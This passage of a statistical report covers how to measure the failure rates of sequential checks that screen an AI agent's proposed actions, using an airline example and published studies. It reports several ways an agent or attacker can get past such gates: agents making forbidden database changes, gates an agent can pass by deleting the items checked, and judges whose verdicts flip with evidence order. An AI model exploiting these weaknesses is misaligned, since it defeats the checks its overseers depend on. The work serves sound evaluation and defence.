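Reliability engineers use "masked" for a slightly different problem, in which a machine has failed and the first inspection doesn't reveal the cause. Flehinger, Reiser and Yashchin, in *Survival with competing risks and masked causes of failures*, combine the results of first inspections with definitive diagnoses for a small sample of the masked cases. Their method assumes that the risks are independent. *Inference for the dependent competing risks model with masked causes of failure* allows for dependence, and also considers what an analyst can identify without definitive diagnoses. The airline's task is easier because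 it can run the missing check on a stored proposal.

### Rotating the order

Some pipelines can't continue after a failure, for example because the airline bought software that returns only the first reason for rejection. If the airline can still change the order of the checks, it can recover every overlap from first-failure records alone. To do this, it randomly assigns each proposal to one of several orders, so that the groups of proposals differ only by chance.

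Write Q(S) for the share of proposals that pass every check in a set S. In the order A, B, C, the share left after the first check is Q(A), the share left after two is Q(AB), and the share left after all three is Q(ABC). Each order therefore reveals the probability of no failure within each of its opening sets. It reveals nothing else, because each recorded rate is just the difference between one of these shares and the next. For the airline, three orders give:

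| Order | Left after one check | Left after two checks | Left after three checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, B, C | Q(A) = 0.82 | Q(AB) = 0.74 | Q(ABC) = 0.70 |
| B, C, A | Q(B) = 0.84 | Q(BC) = 0.76 | Q(ABC) = 0.70 |
| C, A, B | Q(C) = 0.87 | Q(AC) = 0.75 | Q(ABC) = 0.70 |

These orders cover every possible set of checks. To find the share that fails both A and B, start with all proposals and subtract those that pass A and those that pass B. This subtracts the proposals that pass both checks twice, so add them back once. The same method, called inclusion and exclusion, works for the other overlaps:

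- Fail A and B: 1 − 0.82 − 0.84 + 0.74 = 0.08
- Fail A and C: 1 − 0.82 − 0.87 + 0.75 = 0.06
- Fail B and C: 1 − 0.84 − 0.87 + 0.76 = 0.05
- Fail all three: 1 − 0.82 − 0.84 − 0.87 + 0.74 + 0.75 + 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.02

Per 1,000 proposals, that is 80, 60, 50 and 20. Subtracting the 20 that fail all three checks from each pair's count leaves 60, 40 and 30 proposals that fail exactly two. Of the 180 that fail A, 120 (60 + 40 + 20) also fail another check, so 60 fail only A. The same subtraction gives 50 for B and 40 for C, which completes the original table.

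For J checks, J orders are enough to find all the underlying rates, because each check needs to run first in only one order. Finding the whole joint distribution usually takes more orders, because every set of checks must run before the remaining checks in at least one order. Each order starts with only one set of each size, so there must be at least as many orders as there are sets of the most common size. This minimum is the largest binomial coefficient of J, which is 3 for three checks, 6 for four and 462 for eleven.

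That number of orders is also enough. By a classical theorem in combinatorics, one can divide all the subsets into exactly this many chains, where each set in a chain contains the one before it. Each chain gives an order in which the checks run as they join the chain, and any left over run last. For example, the chain {B}, {B, D}, {A, B, D} gives the order BDAC. For four checks, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, ACBD and BDAC cover all 15 sets.

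Rotation has a larger sampling error. With 1,000 proposals in three equal groups, B runs first on only 333, so the standard error for its underlying rate is 2.0 percentage points. The error is larger for the overlap of all three checks, because the calculation adds and subtracts seven uncertain shares. If the true overlap is 2%, its standard error is 2.4 points, so the estimate could easily be negative.

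The next table compares the designs for 1,000 proposals. The errors are in percentage points and refer to the agent's long-run rates.

| Design | Extra runs of B | Extra runs of C | Error for B's underlying rate | Error for share failing all three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 random proposals take every check | 36 | 52 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Half of the stopped proposals continue | 90 | 130 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
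| Three orders in equal rotation | 37 | 120 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Every proposal takes every check | 180 | 260 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

(The estimates for the 200 random proposals ignore the rest of the log. Rotation also saves 123 runs of A.)

Continuing after failure is clearly better than rotation where the pipeline allows it, since it uses C about as often and gives smaller errors. Rotation also needs checks that work in any position, which rules out a judge that can't read badly formatted proposals. But rotation provides a useful test, because about the same share of proposals should pass all the checks in every order. A difference too large for chance would mean that a check alters the proposals or that a check's verdict depends on its position.

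Some orders can also take much longer than others. Butler and Saxena (2000), in *An empirical study on the effects of test type ordering*, compared an exhaustive set of orders for chip tests by the tester time each would take. The airline could send 90% of proposals through its usual fast order and 5% through each of the others, but its estimates of the rates that only those other orders reveal would have larger errors.

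### Recording failures without blocking

A gate can also log a failure and let the action proceed. Im, in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, included this among four settings of the same gate on τ²-bench:

| Setting | What happens when the gate objects to a database change |
|---|---|
| No gate | There is no gate to object |
| Record only | The gate logs the failure and the change proceeds |
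| Correct | The agent gets up to two new attempts, then the last version proceeds |
| Correct and block | The agent gets the same attempts, then the gate blocks the change and ends the episode |

Im ran 2,160 episodes, each a conversation about one customer's request, on airline and retail tasks. Without a gate, 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%) contained a database change in a task that called for none. All but two of the 60 were in airline tasks, where the rate was 19.3%.

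The strictest setting didn't significantly reduce these forbidden changes. Im compared it with no gate for each combination of two agent models and two kinds of task. For the smaller model on airline tasks, 11 matched pairs of episodes had a forbidden change only without the gate, and 4 had one only with it. The gate seemed to do harm for the larger model on retail tasks, where the agent correctly made or withheld a change only without the gate in 17 pairs and only with it in 4. Neither difference was significant after correction for the eight tests. Im did not test the record-only setting separately. That setting should not change the agent's behaviour, because the agent never learns of the objection.

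The traces suggest that the gate may have done harm because its model read at most 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the order's status appeared at character 950, so the gate rejected a legitimate change five times and then ended the episode. About 59% of the retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of the airline ones, but Im didn't measure how much of the difference this explains.

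The same mistake would not have harmed the customer in the record-only setting, which is a good reason to run a record-only trial before a new gate is allowed to block.

The record-only setting is dangerous because it lets every forbidden action proceed. Where a gate is the only protection, the setting is safe only offline, on stored proposals, or in a sandbox where the database is a copy and nothing reaches a real customer. In a live service, a new check can safely record without blocking only if the existing gates can still block. The airline can get the verdicts of A, B and C without letting anything through, by running all three before it blocks a proposal.

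Letting an action proceed does reveal its consequences, but the rest of the episode then describes the agent without a blocking gate.

A record of what happened can also catch failures that a judge model misses. In 120 episodes that people had labelled, Im found that the main judge passed all 11 with a confirmed forbidden change. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one took place. This result was largely guaranteed, because an unexpected change was part of the definition of these failures. The program caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about a change to be wrong. In most of those it missed, the task called for a change and one took place, but with the wrong content or timing.

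### Dividing each failure equally

Complete verdicts are awkward to put in a single chart, because the underlying counts add up to more than the 300 proposals stopped. The equal split that shared out credit for repairs avoids this. It counts a proposal that fails two checks as half a failure for each, and one that fails three as a third for each:

- A: 60 + 60/2 + 40/2 + 20/3 = 116.7
- B: 50 + 60/2 + 30/2 + 20/3 = 101.7
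- C: 40 + 40/2 + 30/2 + 20/3 = 81.7

The equal-split counts match the average counts over all six orders because, if a proposal fails m checks, each of the m is equally likely to run before the others in a random order. The log therefore puts the proposal under each of them with probability 1/m, and adding these probabilities over all the proposals gives the equal split. Averaging over only the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B gives 120, 97 and 83 instead, because A runs before B in two of those three orders.

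The equal split is also a Shapley value, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among players. The Shapley value averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Here the players are the checks, and the result of a group of checks is the number of proposals it stops. Each check adds the number of proposals that fail it and pass all the earlier checks, which is its recorded count in that order.

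Mortality statistics have a similar problem because a death certificate can list several causes, but official figures usually count only the "underlying cause", the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. This cause corresponds to the single label in a log, not to the underlying rate of a check.

In *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016) split each of the 552,571 deaths in France in 2010 equally among its causes, which averaged 3.4 per death. This lowered the death rate from cancers and other tumours by 36% and raised the rate from skin diseases by 69%. They found it more useful to give half of each death to the underlying cause and divide the rest among conditions outside the main chain of events, because the later links in that chain are only consequences. This weighting raised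 the diabetes rate by 30%, whereas the equal split lowered it by 25%.

The equal split is therefore not neutral when one fault leads to others, because it spreads a single fault over several checks.

In *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022) show how much a death rate can depend on the way causes are counted. The rate for high blood pressure was 2.2 per 100,000 people when they counted it only as the underlying cause, 76.4 when they counted every death certificate that mentioned it, and 12.5 when they used a similar half-and-half weighting. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* uses the same weighting.

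Counting every mention can also make results look more certain than they are. *Educational inequalities in all-cause and cause-specific mortality among people with gout* cites simulations in which this made confidence intervals too narrow, because one death can count as several. The airline would therefore calculate margins of error from the number of proposals, not the 470 failures.

### What to publish

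A developer can fit most of what readers need into one table. For the airline's 1,000 proposals, it would be:

| | Check A | Check B | Check C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position in the order used | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Proposals that reached the check | 1,000 | 820 | 740 |
| Logged as first failure | 180 | 80 | 40 |
| Failures if the check ran first | 180 | 160 | 130 |
| Failures if the check ran last | 60 | 50 | 40 |
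| Failures that also fail A | – | 80 | 60 |
| Failures that also fail B | 80 | – | 50 |
| Failures that also fail C | 60 | 50 | – |
| Equal split | 117 | 102 | 82 |

(The equal split adds up to 301 here because of rounding.)

The first-place row gives the underlying count and the last-place row gives the sole-failure count, which are the highest and lowest counts that reordering could produce. The next three rows are the co-occurrence table. With three checks, readers can work out the number that fail all of them. For A, this is 60 + 80 + 60 − 180 = 20. With four or more checks, pairwise counts are not enough, and the developer should publish the count for every combination of failures that occurs.

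If some figures come from a sample, the table also needs the sampling rates and standard errors. The raw log should show whether an item passed a check or never reached it. Im's trace format similarly marks each step as disabled, skipped, executed or not reached.

The first three rows require no extra check runs. If a developer publishes only those rows, readers can still calculate that between 8% and 26% of proposals would fail B.

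## When the checks themselves are wrong

When the airline runs every check on every proposal, it finds that 160 of its 1,000 proposals fail check B. The number that break the airline's policy, which is the fault B is meant to detect, may be different because B's verdicts can be wrong. B may reject a refund that the fare allows, or pass one that the fare forbids.

A check's false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it fails, and its miss rate is the share of faulty items that it passes. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) insist on reporting both, because a check can avoid all misses by rejecting everything, or all false alarms by accepting everything.

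They also show that a low miss rate can mean little. Their gates caught all 209 damaged versions they made of finished work, but they had already used the same collection of damage to repair the gates. When they tried new kinds of damage without repairing the gates further, the gates missed 23.3%.

### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose B misses 10% of policy violations and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound proposals. Write m for the miss rate, a for the false-alarm rate, p for the share of proposals that B flags and t for the share that really break policy. The flagged proposals are the violations that B catches plus the sound proposals that it wrongly stops:

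p = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × a

Solving for t gives

t = (p − a) / (1 − m − a)

If B flags 16% of 1,000 proposals, the share that breaks policy is 0.11/0.85, or 12.9%, which is about 129 proposals. B catches 116 of them and misses 13. The other 44 of the 160 proposals it rejects comply with policy.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to language models used as judges.

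The formula can return impossible values. If B had flagged only 4% of proposals, the estimate would be −1.2%, because a 5% false-alarm rate should produce more flags than that even if no proposals were faulty. If B had flagged more than 90%, the estimate would exceed 100%. If the miss and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, the denominator is zero. B then flags sound and faulty proposals equally often, so the share it flags doesn't depend on the share that are faulty.

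Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a model judge to estimate how often AI systems recommend products that aren't in the catalogue. For a catalogue of films, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets an estimate to zero if the flagged rate is below the judge's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. This avoids negative percentages, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that the true rate is zero.

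Even when a corrected rate is a possible value, it may be very uncertain. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) corrected the results of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. They estimated the test's false-alarm rate from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

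No correction can make up for a gate that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its gate flagged none of 100 conversations, though human review confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge model behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests, so none of these notes could trigger it. The notes were also poorly labelled. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice.

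### Errors in a sequence

When the checks run in order, A's mistakes distort the record for B as well. Suppose 20 of A's 180 rejects are well formed and authorised, and 8 of those 20 break policy. The log lists those 8 under a fault they don't have and omits their policy violation. If A misses a fault, the proposal goes on to B, which may stop it for another reason, and nobody records the original fault.

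B's error rates can also change with its position. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new proposals break policy, 80 of them blatantly. B catches all the blatant violations and half of the 20 subtle ones, so its miss rate is 10%. Now suppose A runs first and stops 70 of the blatant ones because their format is also wrong. B receives 10 blatant and 20 subtle violations and misses 10 of the 30, so its miss rate rises to 33%. An analyst who corrected B's 20 catches using the original 10% miss rate would estimate 22 violations among the proposals that reached B instead of 30.

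The error rates therefore have to be measured on the same kind of items as the flagged rate. To correct B's underlying rate, the airline needs B's error rates over all proposals, including those A rejects. If B misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable proposals, the log's range of 8% to 26% for proposals that fail B becomes 3.5% to 24.7% for actual violations.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models grade two models' answers to exam questions and measured each judge's quality as 1 minus the sum of its two error rates, which is the denominator of the correction. In biology, one judge scored 0.18 when grading Gemma 3 and 0.53 when grading Qwen 2.5. With differences like this, using a single set of error rates for both models can be worse than not correcting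 at all. In one comparison, it made the more accurate model look clearly less accurate.

### Verification bias

To estimate a check's error rates, reviewers have to determine whether some of the items really are faulty. They naturally look at the items the check flagged, which distorts the estimates. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for it in 1983.

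*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. A biopsy would show who has it, but most patients with a normal scan never get one.

| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
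| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%) and cleared 35 of 60 healthy patients (58%). The correction takes the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each row and applies it to everyone in that row. After the correction, the scan catches only 67 of 117 cancers (57%) and clears 350 of 383 healthy patients (91%).

The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to do a biopsy did not depend on whether they had cancer. If doctors had chosen the 40 because of worrying symptoms, 5 in 40 would be too high a rate for the other 360.

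*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to three screening tests for prostate cancer. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, so the method applies his result to the other 220. He had the biopsy because separate software had detected a lesion, and the assumption excludes this kind of selection. Day and colleagues repeat the advice that a random share of people with negative results should have the definitive test.

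The airline could follow that advice after running B on all 1,000 proposals. Suppose reviewers examine half of the 160 that B flagged and find 58 real violations, which implies 116 among the 160. They also examine a tenth of the 840 that B passed. If they find one violation there, they would estimate that B missed 10, a miss rate of 8%. The estimated rate would be 15% if they found two and zero if they found none. Cronin and Vickers similarly found that the share of cancers a scan seemed to catch rose from 77% to 87% when one fewer of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer. The airline should therefore spend much of its reviewing effort on proposals that B passed.

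The flagged items are enough for reviewers to learn a gate's precision, the share of its rejections that are right. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a test's predictive values, such as precision, stay unbiased if the choice of whom to verify depends only on the test's result.

### Firings, precision and importance

Reddy and colleagues audited the precision of their five candidate airline gates. They counted a rejection as a true block if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change, and as a false block if the solution made it. They also removed each gate in turn and measured how the share of successful runs changed.

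| Gate | Firings | True blocks | False blocks | Precision | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ineligible cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% | −2 |
| Change to an unread record | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic-economy fare | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% | +4 |

A set of four gates that excluded the basic-economy gate raised gpt-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repeat with 750 runs per condition gave nearly the same gain. But when Reddy and colleagues removed the gates one at a time, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

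The removal effects of 2 to 6 points could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the gain from the four gates together was about 9 points either way. The results give no sign that the other four gates help the agent succeed, but they don't establish that those gates do harm.

The number of times a gate fires is a poor guide to its importance, because false blocks count as much as true ones. The baggage gate fired more often than the basic-economy and passenger-count gates combined, but 40 of its 42 rejections blocked a change that the reference solution makes. Repeated attempts also add to the count. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs. And if two gates overlap, one may make the same rejections when the other is removed.

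Even a correct block doesn't complete the task. All nine of the passenger-count gate's blocks were correct, but the success rate was slightly higher without the gate. The gate still has value, because preventing a forbidden change protects the airline even if the agent then fails the task, and the success rate doesn't measure that protection.

The precision figures may count some unnecessary blocks as true, because a change can be absent from the reference solution without breaking policy. The audit also doesn't measure misses, which can happen when a gate's code crashes, because the system records the error and lets the call through.

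### Gates that test less than their names suggest

Rastogi (2026) used eight gates to check the materials for an experiment in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Language models chose between short profiles and named a fact missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact to see whether the choice changed, and made three other edits for comparison. The gates tested each set of edits before any model saw it. A set was excluded if it failed any gate, and an item was dropped if none of its sets passed.

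In the three parts of the experiment, 32% to 44% of the attempted items passed preparation. Gate 8 excluded the most items in every part. It required a third profile to still lack the missing fact after an irrelevant sentence was added, so a profile that already stated the fact could never pass. An early version of the program picked the third profile without checking for the fact. After Rastogi made the program prefer profiles that lacked it, the program produced 25% to 35% more usable items per model. Many of the earlier exclusions therefore came from the program's choice of profile, not from a defect in the item.

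Two other gates were weaker than they seemed. Gate 3 compared the lengths of the added sentences, but the program had already selected sentences to match on length, so no finished item could fail it. Gate 5 was supposed to exclude sentences that mentioned another candidate, but it searched only for the candidate's exact full title. It missed such mentions in 28.0% of the relevant sentences and 4.3% of the irrelevant ones. This could have created a false effect, although the main effects grew when Rastogi left those items out.

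The surviving items were also unrepresentative. In the first part, the models had originally answered 72.9% of them correctly, compared with 50.2% of all attempted items.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates that an agent could satisfy by removing what they were meant to check, all in code that had passed review. One gate required a set of accounts to balance and every transaction to have a category, so an agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions. A gate like this records few failures in a failure profile, which looks like good performance.

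### Judges whose verdict depends on the order of the evidence

Correcting for a check's errors still assumes that the check has one verdict, or at least one stable chance of failure, for each item. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested this assumption with 98 actions that customer-service agents had proposed. Seven judge models received the policy, the conversation and the proposed action, and decided whether to allow the action, ask the user or block it. Bounite and Iklassov presented the same evidence in several orders.

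When the order of the evidence changed, six of the judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. When the researchers repeated a request in the same order, no judge changed its decision on more than 4 actions, so a developer who tested the judges only by repeating requests would have thought them dependable. For the three most stable judges, every action whose decision changed was allowed in one order and blocked in another. An attacker could exploit this, because whoever submits a request to such a gate may also choose the order of its evidence.

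The underlying rate for a judge like this depends on how the evidence is arranged. The airline could define check C's rate for one fixed order or as an average over random orders. The airline also needs to keep the exact request C would have received, because if an engineer runs C on a stored proposal and puts the policy after the conversation instead of before it, the verdict may differ from the pipeline's.

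Bounite and Iklassov's remedy is to show the judge three random orders and act only if all three decisions agree. This cut contradictions between two separate evaluations of the same action from 3–47% to at most 2%. It takes three times as many judge calls, and the judges reached no decision on 5% to 65% of the actions. The actions had no reference answers, so the results don't show whether the decisions became more accurate. A log would need a separate category for undecided actions, since Yang's comparison of judges changed depending on how escalations were counted.

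### What a full run removes and what it leaves

Running every check on every proposal removes masking, so A's false alarms no longer hide B's verdicts. It also lets the airline measure each check's errors on all proposals, instead of only those that passed the earlier checks, provided that someone knows which proposals are faulty.

The checks' false alarms remain, and they accumulate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a gate that items must pass never lets more faulty items through but can stop more sound ones. If each of the airline's three checks independently failed 5% of sound proposals, together they would stop 14.3% of the sound proposals. If checks raise false alarms on the same proposals, the faults they look for will also appear to occur together.

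A full run can also count a broken test as a pass. In four of Bounite and Iklassov's runs, the model's software rejected all 400 requests, and the benchmark reported that no attack had succeeded. They recommend recording such cases as inconclusive.

Finally, some faults pass every check in a full run, including those that no check was designed to find. The airline can estimate how common these are only by having people examine a random sample of the proposals that passed. People overlook faults too. When two reviewers read the same 80 conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on 8. The airline's reviewers would therefore need a shared written definition of a policy violation before they start, as Beesetty's raters had.
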